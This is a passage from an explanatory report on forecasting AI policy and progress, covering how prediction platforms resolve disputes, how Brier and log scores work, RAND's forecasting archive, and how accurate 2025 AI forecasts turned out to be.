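At Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. They treat the criteria much like a contract and follow the text where they can, so that people who have read it carefully know what they are forecasting. Anyone can object to a resolution by tagging the administrators in a comment, and the administrators sometimes correct it. They require stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear wording if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This gives people a reason to report unclear wording early and makes it harder for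 someone with a bad score to dispute the resolution afterwards by claiming the question was ambiguous.

On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally decides how it resolves. This can matter a lot for questions like *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, whose author defined a "serious incident" as one involving death, serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. For incidents caused by misaligned AI agents, the evidence also had to show unambiguously that the system had acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals its users and developers hadn't intended. Traders gave a serious incident of this kind a 47% chance.

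One trader objected that nothing would ever meet the standard of "directly and unambiguously" and that the result would "say more about the resolver than the question". Causes are rarely that clear, and traders couldn't tell whether the author would accept evidence that satisfied most people or would need an investigator's sworn statement. The trader suggested either beginning the question with "Will I believe that...", which would at least make clear who was judging, or using a public repository of AI incidents.

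The author replied that the aim was to exclude rumour and speculation. Official confirmation that AI was directly involved would be enough, without proof that the incident couldn't have happened otherwise. That standard is much easier to meet than the original wording suggests, at least for incidents that don't depend on an AI system's intentions. The author also agreed to watch the repositories, whose labels can also be disputed.

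Question writers usually face a trade-off between strict wording, which can miss the point, and broad wording, which needs a trusted judge. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) is an extreme example of a question that is easy to judge. It concerned the site's own crowd forecast for a federal safety-check mandate by January 2029. Software could settle it, but the answer (No) reflects forecasters' opinions rather than the law.

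### Votes and exchanges

Polymarket's international site hands disputes to an outside service called UMA. People who hold UMA's crypto tokens vote on the answer. Votes from those who hold more tokens carry more weight, and anyone who votes with the minority pays a penalty. The penalty is meant to encourage correct answers, but it also gives voters a reason to guess what the largest holders will do.

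Only 0.2% of Polymarket contracts lead to a vote, a spokeswoman said, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. Even so, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put total trading in disputed Polymarket events at about $972 million.

The voters often have a financial stake in the result. The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Over a year, at least one voter had money on the bet being decided in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. One voter defended the practice, arguing that people with no money at stake spend at most five minutes on research. He may be right about the effort, but a voter with a bet also has a reason to look for evidence that favors his own side.

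Losing traders have little recourse. They can argue with token holders on the chat site Discord, but Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes in its terms of use and rarely overrules a vote. It has more influence through its clarifications. After it clarified a disputed market about a conversation between Trump and Xi Jinping, dozens of voters switched sides.

Polymarket had a market on whether Trump would create a national bitcoin reserve in his first 100 days. He signed an order officially establishing one, but Jaupi's *Polymarket Stalls on BTC Reserve Market Despite Trump's Executive Order* reported that the market was still unresolved, with $10.5 million in limbo, after other platforms had settled theirs. A similar dispute could easily arise over whether the president will "establish" an AI safety regime, since an order can create something on paper long before it exists in practice.

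The question of whether a voluntary accord counts as regulation resembles a dispute that held up a $345 million market on peace with Iran. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement was enough (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

Late disclosure by a company can also cause disputes. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June, a day after the deadline of a Polymarket market on whether it would sell. Token holders voted to resolve the market as No. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* points out that the rules referred to the date of the sale, not of the announcement. Polymarket added a note saying that later confirmation didn't count. Under the same approach, an AI company that broke a safety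 promise could affect the answer by delaying its disclosure until after the deadline.

Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, settles disputes itself. When the rapper Cardi B danced in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show without clearly singing, Kalshi's traders couldn't agree whether she had "performed". The exchange used a rule for ambiguous outcomes and settled at the last price before it paused trading, paying 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, according to Fortune (2026). Polymarket's market on the same event resolved Yes. A complaint about Kalshi's decision went to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator.

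Settling a market at its last price divides the money without ruling yes or no, but it makes the market useless as a test of forecasting. If 26% were entered as the outcome, a final forecast of 26% would look perfect whatever had happened.

| Who decides | Who can object | What the resolver might gain |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative's staff | Forecasters could seek clarification, with no stated appeal | A reputation for useful forecasts |
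| Metaculus administrators | Anyone, in a comment | Forecasters' trust |
| Manifold authors | Traders, in the comments | Play money, if they have bet |
| UMA token holders | Traders can dispute a proposed answer, and Polymarket occasionally steps in | Winnings on their own bets, and no penalty if they side with the majority |
| Kalshi | Traders can complain to the exchange or the CFTC | Continued trading and fewer legal problems |

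Judges without a financial stake seem preferable for AI policy questions, which depend heavily on the meaning of words like "restrict" and "require". The sums traded on these questions are also often too small to pay for much careful research. Trading in Polymarket's AI safety bill market, for example, had reached only about $99,000 by early June.

### Sources, fallbacks and edge cases

Naming a source in advance leaves the resolver less to decide. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* gives the rules for a market on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The rules specify which page and column to use and that the style control setting must be off. Resolution is delayed if the site is temporarily down, and the market resolves No if the site closes permanently.

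That fallback is clear, but if the website closes, it treats the question as if no model had reached the score. Metaculus normally tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one. This keeps the question about its original subject but relies on the administrators' judgement. An author can override this policy, for instance by saying that the question tracks one organisation's publications, regardless of what other sources report.

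A source can also be available but wrong. Protos describes a Polymarket question that asked whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts and named a tracking website as its source. The website showed more than $3 billion, but its total relied on false claims by the department. The resolver had to choose between following the written rules and resolving the question according to the facts. A question about whether an AI company has kept a safety promise would run the same risk if it named the company's own report as the source.

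Manifold's *SOAI#10* is about whether Trump would issue an "unconstitutional" executive order to ban state AI laws. It resolves according to the 2026 *State of AI Report*'s assessment of its own prediction, so the people who made the prediction also grade it. If they haven't graded it by the end of 2026, the market's creator will ask Anthropic's best model to decide. Anthropic has an interest in what happens to state AI laws, so a model from a company with no stake in the question would be better, if one exists.

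Question writers can also decide difficult cases before they happen. One Manifold market is about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state AI laws. Its author explains that a bill with only a narrow preemption clause would count, but a federal law that merely conflicted with state rules would not. On 19 November 2025 the author added that an executive order wouldn't count either. Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December. The clarification may have been unwelcome to anyone who had already bet on an order, and Metaculus is cautious about clarifying open questions for that reason.

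Worked examples are especially useful for questions about companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't remove safety restrictions from its usage policy. Polymarket ran a question, whose rules appear on Struct, on whether the two would reach "any commercial agreement" for defence staff to use Anthropic's models by 30 April. An agreement would count as Yes whether Anthropic gave up its restrictions or the Pentagon accepted them. A question about whether the company would keep its commitment would have needed to cover the terms of the agreement.

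Question writers can cover more of these possibilities by asking about the same event in several ways, as with the two questions about release and access. The scores need careful handling in a track record, because one surprise can produce several bad scores at once.

### A council of judges

Metaculus names a resolution council in advance for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council, which can be a single person, chooses the answer that best fits the question and its criteria. Metaculus can appoint a replacement if a member is unavailable.

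Under an earlier proposal, a council of at least five AI researchers would decide yes-or-no questions for several forecasting projects by majority vote. Members would receive a token payment and wouldn't have to explain their decisions. The low pay gives them little to gain from either answer, though their employers might prefer one. Publishing reasons would help forecasters learn how the council interprets difficult wording.

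A council could also judge what would have happened in different circumstances. The proposal's example was a forecast made in 2000 that an AI would teach itself to play Othello at a superhuman level by 2020. The technology probably existed by then, but the forecast would fail if nobody had bothered to build the system. The council could instead decide whether somebody could have built it.

The same approach might help with the LEAP question. If a company withholds a dangerous model, a council could judge whether the government would have blocked its release. That is closer to what people want to know about the government's willingness to act, but it is much harder than judging an Othello program because a council can't run an experiment on a government. The council's question would probably work best alongside the original one, with the two scored separately.

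Language models might take over some of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve questions at scale. Wen and colleagues set out to test whether models with web access could match the quality of UMA's decisions. Models could read far more evidence than a volunteer council, but somebody would still have to decide whose interpretation of "restrict" they should follow.

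### What annulment costs

Metaculus can close a question without an answer in two ways. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, perhaps because an assumption has failed. It doesn't score either kind of question. It may also annul a question that had no realistic way to resolve No, such as one that could end only with the discovery of a secret breach, because forecasters could safely put a high probability on Yes.

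Annulling a question is fair to individual forecasters, who shouldn't get a bad score because the question's writer failed to foresee something. But it can distort the overall record. Suppose someone gives 90% to each of 20 questions about AI rules. Sixteen resolve Yes, one resolves No, and the platform annuls three because a new government scrapped the policies they relied on. The published record shows 16 out of 17, or 94%, so the forecaster looks slightly too cautious. If the three annulled questions counted as No, the figure would be 80%, and the forecaster would look overconfident.

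The unscored 90% forecast about a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP raises this problem. Forecasters who expect a question to be annulled whenever the policy is repealed can ignore the chance of repeal, so their 90% means "90% if the policy survives". An official who reads it as a plain 90% will be too confident that the event will happen. Platforms could reduce the confusion by stating in the criteria what happens to the question if the policy is repealed, and by pairing each such question with one on whether the policy will survive.

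## How are forecasts scored, and how are track records published?

Once a resolver declares the answer to a question, a formula turns each forecast on it into a score. Most forecasting sites use the Brier score or the logarithmic score, then adjust for how hard the question was and how long each forecast stood.

### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for each possible answer:

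Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + …

Here p is the forecast probability of an answer, and o is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers count only the Yes answer, which halves every score. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 on the full version and 0.09 on the halved one, so anyone comparing two track records needs to know which version each uses.

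The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability p that the forecaster gave to the correct answer:

log score = ln(p)

Higher scores are better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else gets a negative number. Metaculus bases all its scores on this formula.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if people get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. A rule that gives people the probability they put on the correct answer, so that 80% earns 0.8, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why with the example of a fair die. A forecaster who knows that the die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%.

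The Brier score and the log score are both proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q. Her expected score on the halved Brier version is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she can't change it. The second is zero if she reports her true belief and positive otherwise. Since a lower score is better, her best strategy is to report what she believes.

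If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected log score is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Misreporting lowers her expected score by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with natural logarithms, which McCaslin and colleagues used with base-2 logarithms to value questions.

The two rules differ most on unlikely events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.96 and 2.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score therefore seems better for questions about AI disasters or drastic new laws, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% can matter a great deal. Its drawback is that one very wrong forecast can outweigh years of good ones. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus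 infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

### Scoring the healthcare question

On the first day of Good Judgment Open's healthcare question, the crowd gave the five ranges 0%, 7%, 72.5%, 18.5% and 2%. If the third range (105 to 134) is correct, that forecast scores:

0² + 0.07² + 0.275² + 0.185² + 0.02² = 0.115

If the fourth range (135 to 164) is correct, it scores:

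0² + 0.07² + 0.725² + 0.815² + 0.02² = 1.195

Someone who knew nothing and gave each range 20% would score 0.80 whatever happened. If the total were 140, the crowd would score much worse than that, even though it had put most of its probability on an adjacent range.

The ordinary Brier score ignores the order of the ranges. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, notes that one could argue that a score should account for the distance between ordered categories. GJ Open has a special rule for ordered answers that gives near misses some credit. The usual way to build such a rule is to turn the ranges into a series of yes-or-no questions, score each one, and take the average.

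Here those questions would be whether the total is below 75, below 105, below 135 and below 165. The crowd's forecast implies probabilities of 0%, 7%, 79.5% and 98%. If the fourth range is correct, the answers are No, No, No and Yes, and the Brier scores are 0, 0.010, 1.264 and 0.001, which average 0.319. The table shows all five cases.

| Correct range | Crowd forecast | Ordinary Brier score | Score for ordered ranges | Log score |
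|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | 1.565 | 0.954 | minus infinity |
| 75–104 | 7% | 1.425 | 0.454 | −2.66 |
| 105–134 | 72.5% | 0.115 | 0.024 | −0.32 |
| 135–164 | 18.5% | 1.195 | 0.319 | −1.69 |
| 165 or more | 2% | 1.525 | 0.799 | −3.91 |

Under the ordered rule, an even split would score 0.30 if the fourth range is correct, so the crowd would do about as well as a forecaster who knew nothing. That seems fairer, but the boundaries would still matter. One extra incident, taking the total from 134 to 135, would raise the crowd's score from 0.024 to 0.319.

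### Comparing forecasters with each other

A Brier score of 0.3 could be excellent on an unpredictable question but poor on an easy one, so sites publish relative scores, which compare people who forecast the same question.

Good Judgment Open (GJ Open) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative both rank people by relative Brier score. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains the calculation. Each day, the site finds the median Brier score of everyone with a forecast on the question. It subtracts the average of those medians from the person's average Brier score, then multiplies the result by the share of days on which the person had a forecast standing. Negative scores are better, and skipping a question counts as 0. For example, someone who averaged 0.20 while the median averaged 0.30, with a forecast standing on 60% of the days, would get (0.20 − 0.30) × 0.6 = −0.06.

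Metaculus has two scores, and in both of them higher is better. The baseline score compares a forecast with an even split between the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question it is:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 50% scores 0. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. In November 2023, the median score across all resolved yes-or-no questions was +17, the same as assigning the correct answer a 56% probability throughout.

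The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

The table gives an invented example with three forecasters.

| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −46 | +106 |
| 70% | +4 | +29 |
| 90% | +42 | −135 |

Each column adds up to zero because any points one forecaster gains are lost by others. The middle forecaster scores above average whichever way the question resolves. Crowd forecasts also tend to sit in the middle, which helps explain why they usually have positive peer scores.

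One Metaculus leaderboard ranks people by their average peer score, and another by the sum of their baseline scores. The average favors people who research a few questions thoroughly, while the sum favors people who answer hundreds. Neither measures absolute skill, because a peer score of +20 is easier to get against newcomers than against professionals, and a large baseline total may only mean that someone answered many easy questions.

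### Forecasts that change over time

Forecasters can usually revise their numbers until a question closes, so a site has to decide how much each version counts. Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood. In its five-day example, someone joins on the second day and scores −32 that day, +49 on each of the next two days and +68 on the last. The first day counts as 0, so the average is +27. This rewards people for joining early if they expect to score above zero.

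Questions that can close early are harder to score. Many AI governance questions are like this, because they ask whether something will happen before a certain date and close as soon as it does. Sempere and Lawsen argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that GJ Open's scoring rule is not proper, and early closing is one way such a rule can fail.

For example, a question on whether a government will announce a chip rule might stay open for up to two months, closing early if the rule is announced. There is a 20% chance of an announcement at the end of the first month and, if none comes then, a 20% chance at the end of the second. At the outset, the chance of an announcement is therefore 36%.

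GJ Open averages the daily Brier scores over the days on which a person had a forecast. If the rule arrives early, the first month's forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up only half. A forecaster choosing her number for the first month should therefore give full weight to an early Yes (20%), but half weight to a late Yes (16%) and to a No (64%). The number that gives her the best expected score is:

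(0.20 + 0.08) ÷ (0.20 + 0.08 + 0.32) = 47%

If scores are averaged only over the time a question is open, a forecaster who believes an event has a 36% chance of happening within two months can expect a better score by saying 47%. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the question's planned length and giving a score of 0 for the time after an early ending. The first month then always makes up half the score, and her expected score is highest when she says 36%. The drawback is that people who correctly predicted an early event can be disappointed by how few points they get.

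The sites also differ on whether people can abandon a forecast. GJ Open doesn't allow it, because forecasters would leave when they saw a bad score coming. The RAND Forecasting Initiative let people quit a question and stopped scoring them on it from then on. A forecaster who had given a bill a 90% chance of passing could quit once it was clearly failing and avoid an even worse score, so some records on RAND's leaderboards may look slightly better than they should.

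A person could also do quite well by copying the crowd forecast, since it beats most individuals. Metaculus hides the crowd forecast for a while at the start of many tournament questions, and can give extra weight to forecasts made in that period. It also has a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* similarly uses a single snapshot, taken on 17 January. This puts everyone on equal terms, but it tests only what people could foresee in January, not how well they followed later news.

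### Why a first prize rewards extreme forecasts

A proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score, so the guarantee doesn't hold in a contest with one prize, where they care about finishing first.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how a prize for the most accurate forecaster can reward misreporting. In its example, two people forecast one event. One believes it has an 80% chance and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

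The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Organisers still like single prizes because they attract publicity and are cheap to administer.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. The set of possible winners is finite, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast make no difference to who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance. With n forecasters and scores that run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), it can be written as:

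chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

The chances always add up to 1. If the score is 1 minus the halved Brier score, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning when she reports 80% and 49.4% when she reports 95%. She no longer gains by exaggerating, but the winner is now chosen almost at random. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

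Metaculus chose a different remedy, changing how it divides tournament prize money. Sempere and Lawsen had complained that its tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities and withhold useful information. Until March 2024, a person's share grew exponentially with their total score. It now grows with the square of their total peer score, so someone with a total of 200 gets four times as much as someone with 100. People with negative totals get nothing.

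Squaring still rewards risk somewhat. A person with a sure total of 100 would earn more on average from an even chance of 0 or 200. But exaggerating lowers the expected total, and when a tournament has many independent questions, the luck mostly averages out. Metaculus considers the rule effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters in such tournaments. It would work less well for a tournament with five questions about the same AI bill, where one bold guess could be right on all five. Metaculus often gives highly correlated questions less weight, which should reduce the problem.

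According to its participant consent form, RAND paid each of its best forecasters, the Pro Forecasters, the same monthly rate for ten hours of forecasting. Paying them for their time removes most of the reason to gamble with their forecasts, but some remains because RAND picked the Pros partly for their accuracy over the past year.

Exaggeration by individuals doesn't necessarily make the crowd forecast worse. A simple average of many honest forecasts is often too cautious, because each person has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which the average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. They argue that better ways of combining forecasts already correct for this caution and work best with honest forecasts. This seems right, but GJ Open still displays a simple average of recent forecasts, and RAND started with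 one.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose that every event in a set of questions really has a 70% chance. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. On the halved Brier score, the better forecaster loses by 0.13 when an event doesn't happen (0.49 against 0.36) and wins by 0.07 when it does (0.09 against 0.16). Her average lead per question is:

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

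Her lead on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nine times her expected lead of 0.01. After n independent questions, the uncertainty in her average lead (its standard error) is 0.09 divided by the square root of n. It takes about 340 questions for a lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck. Even then, her measured lead would fall short of that threshold about half the time.

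More generally, if the true chance is p, one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by d, the number of questions needed is:

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

A forecaster who always said 50% in this example could be told apart after 84 questions. One who said 65% would take about 1,340.

These figures assume that both people answer the same questions. If they answer different ones, they no longer share the same luck, and each would need about 1,700 questions for a lead of 0.01 to reach two standard errors, even if all the questions were equally hard. This is a strong reason to prefer relative scores. *ForecastBench*-style tests of AI systems address this by fixing the questions in advance. The first version of *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) used 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank.

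In the same example, the lotteries that encourage honest forecasts are less reliable than total scores at identifying the better forecaster. After 340 questions, she would have the better total score about 98% of the time but would win the most lotteries only about 57% of the time.

Related questions slow things down further, because one mistaken assumption can spoil several forecasts at once. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

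effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number in each related group, and r is the correlation within a group between the forecaster's leads on different questions. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, 60 questions are equivalent to 60 ÷ 3.7, or about 16, independent ones. Matching 340 independent questions would take more than 1,200 such questions.

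Some questions on RAND's platform were very closely related. For example, RAND scored each month's forecasts separately on whether Iran would attack US forces "in the next six months". Forecasts made in December and January cover mostly the same six months, so a single attack in April would decide the outcome of both.

Forecasters can rank high on a leaderboard after answering very few questions. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard from around September 2024 lists each person's relative Brier score and number of questions forecast. The leader had answered 21 questions, but 11 of the top 15 had answered only one. The person in third place had a score of −0.76 from a single question, while the person in 16th had −0.39 from 19. The board apparently added up each person's scores, so one confident forecast of an outcome that surprised everyone else counted for more than many small successes.

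### From Foretell to a read-only archive

RAND's leaderboards date back to Foretell, which CSET started in 2020. INFER (INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) replaced it in 2022. According to RAND (2024), a University of Maryland laboratory ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs, using seed money from Open Philanthropy. They hoped to add classified sites for government staff later. In February 2024 INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and RAND launched it under its own programme that September.

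Forecasters kept their records through these changes. A profile page on RAND's site listed seasons going back to 2020 and a group of questions labelled "Formerly on Foretell". Keeping these records was valuable because few people answer enough questions in one year to show much about their skill.

The operators also published yearly reviews, which are harder to use. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reports 115 questions and 85 paid Pro Forecasters from 26 countries, and says the Pros improved their relative Brier score by "0.447 net brier points" over the season. Readers can't tell how many questions that figure covers. If it is a total across all 115, the improvement is tiny, about 0.004 per question. If it comes from ten questions, the improvement is about 0.045 per question.

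The review for the following year is somewhat better. RAND (2024) counted 32,565 forecasts and 124 questions, and charted how the 50 Pros' combined relative score changed as each question resolved. Readers can see from the chart whether the score improved steadily over many questions, which is harder to achieve by luck than one large jump, but they can't use it to recalculate the scores.

RAND ran the platform until shutting it down in 2026. The closing notice says the Initiative "has concluded", but this refers only to the platform. RAND still uses the Initiative's name for a service that advises researchers and officials on forecasting, partly using data from commercial sites.

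Only a read-only archive of the platform remains. It covers seven seasons, in which 3,433 forecasters submitted 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales (short explanations of their forecasts). That is an average of 59 forecasts per person, including updates to earlier ones, so most people must have answered far fewer than 340 separate questions. The operators published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Even someone who had answered all 298 would have had slightly too few to establish a lead of 0.01, and many of the questions were related.

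RAND says that the archive preserves two things:

- the leaderboards, one for all time and one for each season, with people ranked by relative Brier score under their usernames
- the 298 scored questions, with their answers and the path of the crowd forecast on each

RAND doesn't say whether it has kept the individual forecasts, the rationales or the other 111 questions. The live site showed people their own forecasts next to the crowd's. On one page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's last months, a forecaster gave a 39% chance that an index of US house prices would pass 350 by July 2027, while the crowd gave 52%. The platform closed before the outcome was known.

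From the crowd's daily forecasts and each question's answer, a reader can calculate the crowd's Brier score for each day and check its calibration over 298 questions. Many operators leave less data than this. However, readers can't use these data to recalculate a person's place on the leaderboard, because relative scores depend on the median of everyone's individual scores. They also can't test whether the median forecast, or an average weighted towards people with good records, would have beaten the crowd forecast RAND displayed.

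Some of the missing records may still exist, so a researcher who wants them has good reason to ask RAND. RAND's consent form allowed it to put aggregated forecasts in a public database and to reuse data in later research without connecting it to specific users. The form also said that RAND would keep identifiable data for ten years after the programme closed.

### What the other operators release

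The sites and panels that are still running differ in whom they ask, what they reward and how much they publish.

| Operator | Forecasters | What accuracy earns | Resolver | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Anyone, with bots in some contests | Medals, leaderboard places and shares of prize money | Administrators, or a named council | Crowd forecasts, answers, leaderboards and the scores behind each medal |
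| Good Judgment Open | Anyone | Leaderboard places, and prizes in some competitions | Staff | Crowd forecasts, answers and leaderboards |
| LEAP | Over 300 invited experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public | A better record in the institute's own analysis | Forecasting Research Institute | Questions, typical forecasts for each group, the spread of views and summaries of reasons |
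| Manifold | Anyone | Play money | Usually the question's author | Prices and trading volume |
| Polymarket and Kalshi | Traders | Real money | UMA token holders (Polymarket) or the exchange (Kalshi) | Prices and trading volume |

Metaculus (2026) offers people who build forecasting bots $175,000 a year in prizes, which are now among the largest rewards on the site. It separately ranks major AI models, which all answer its questions using the same prompt.

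It is easy to score market prices but harder to score individual traders. A trader who buys at 20 cents and sells at 40 makes a profit whatever the outcome, and someone who bets $1,000 on a good guess earns more than someone who bets $10 on an excellent one. A list of the most profitable traders therefore doesn't necessarily show who gave the most accurate probabilities.

LEAP's panellists give explicit forecasts, but the institute mostly reports them by group. Readers can score the experts' median forecast, but they have to rely on the institute to learn whether particular experts are consistently better than others.

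### Checking a record

To check a track record from the outside, a reader needs the following for every question, including the ones that were annulled or never scored:

- the full wording and resolution criteria, with the date of any change
- each forecast and the time it was made, or at least the crowd forecast for each day
- the answer, the date of the event and a saved copy of the source that decided it
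- the scoring formula, including how it treats time, late arrivals and early endings

A question's exact wording matters because a forecast can look like a probability without being one. In 2025, LEAP asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" AI progress scenario. The average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers pointed out the error. Experts who were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also answer 23%, but they would think it had almost no chance of being the most popular choice.

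Crowd forecasts also need a note on how the site calculated them. GJ Open displayed the median of recent forecasts until 19 August 2022, then switched to the mean. Questions resolved before that date still show the median, so a comparison of GJ Open's crowd forecasts from 2021 and 2023 would mix the two methods.

The saved copy of the source is important when numbers change later, as the OECD's monthly totals do. By default, GJ Open resolves a question on the first figures released and ignores revisions. The rule is sensible, but a reader who sees only the revised figures could wrongly conclude that the staff made a mistake.

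Annulled questions are the easiest to leave out of a track record. A reader who has the forecasts can test how much these questions matter by scoring each forecast as if the answer had been Yes, then as if it had been No. For example, the unscored 90% forecast about a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have scored 0.02 if the answer was Yes and 1.62 if it was No. If a forecaster had averaged 0.20 on 20 other questions, including this one would change the average to 0.19 with a Yes or 0.27 with a No.

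## How accurate have the forecasts been, by people and by AI systems?

Researchers have checked forecasts of AI technology several times, and crowd forecasts have usually beaten simple guesswork. Scores for forecasts of AI policy alone are much harder to find. In 2023, for example, Metaculus scored 152 of its resolved AI questions, but it didn't score those about laws and export bans separately from those about technology, funding and company strategy.

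On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's halved Brier score was 0.207. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so Metaculus concluded that the crowd was significantly better than chance. But about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. If the AI questions followed the same pattern, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, almost the same as the crowd. A second forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records, did better, at 0.182.

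The crowd did better on the 88 questions about dates and quantities. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier scores over every possible cut-off, as in the rule for ordered ranges. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who thought every value in the allowed range was equally likely.

### Forecasts for 2025

In a more recent survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This group therefore seemed more likely than most to overestimate progress.

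In the table, the no-change forecast simply repeats the starting value. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Crowd's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
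| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

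The crowd's forecasts were very close on two benchmarks and beat the no-change forecast on all five, though only narrowly on SWE-Bench Verified. Its biggest benchmark miss was on Cybench, a hacking test. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on it because doing so would attract scrutiny.

Revenue was almost double the median forecast. The forecasts were low partly because the starting figure was calculated with OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies were at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the December figure would still give only $19.2 billion.

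Public concern, the measure closest to politics, was the only one on which the no-change forecast did best, by a wide margin. Some people who gave very high forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading public issue within the year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On weapons, respondents doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average halved Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

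People who expected human-level machines by 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025. Their forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's, so the survey gives little reason to trust either group's long-term view over the other's.

### The Metaculus tournament and the expert panel

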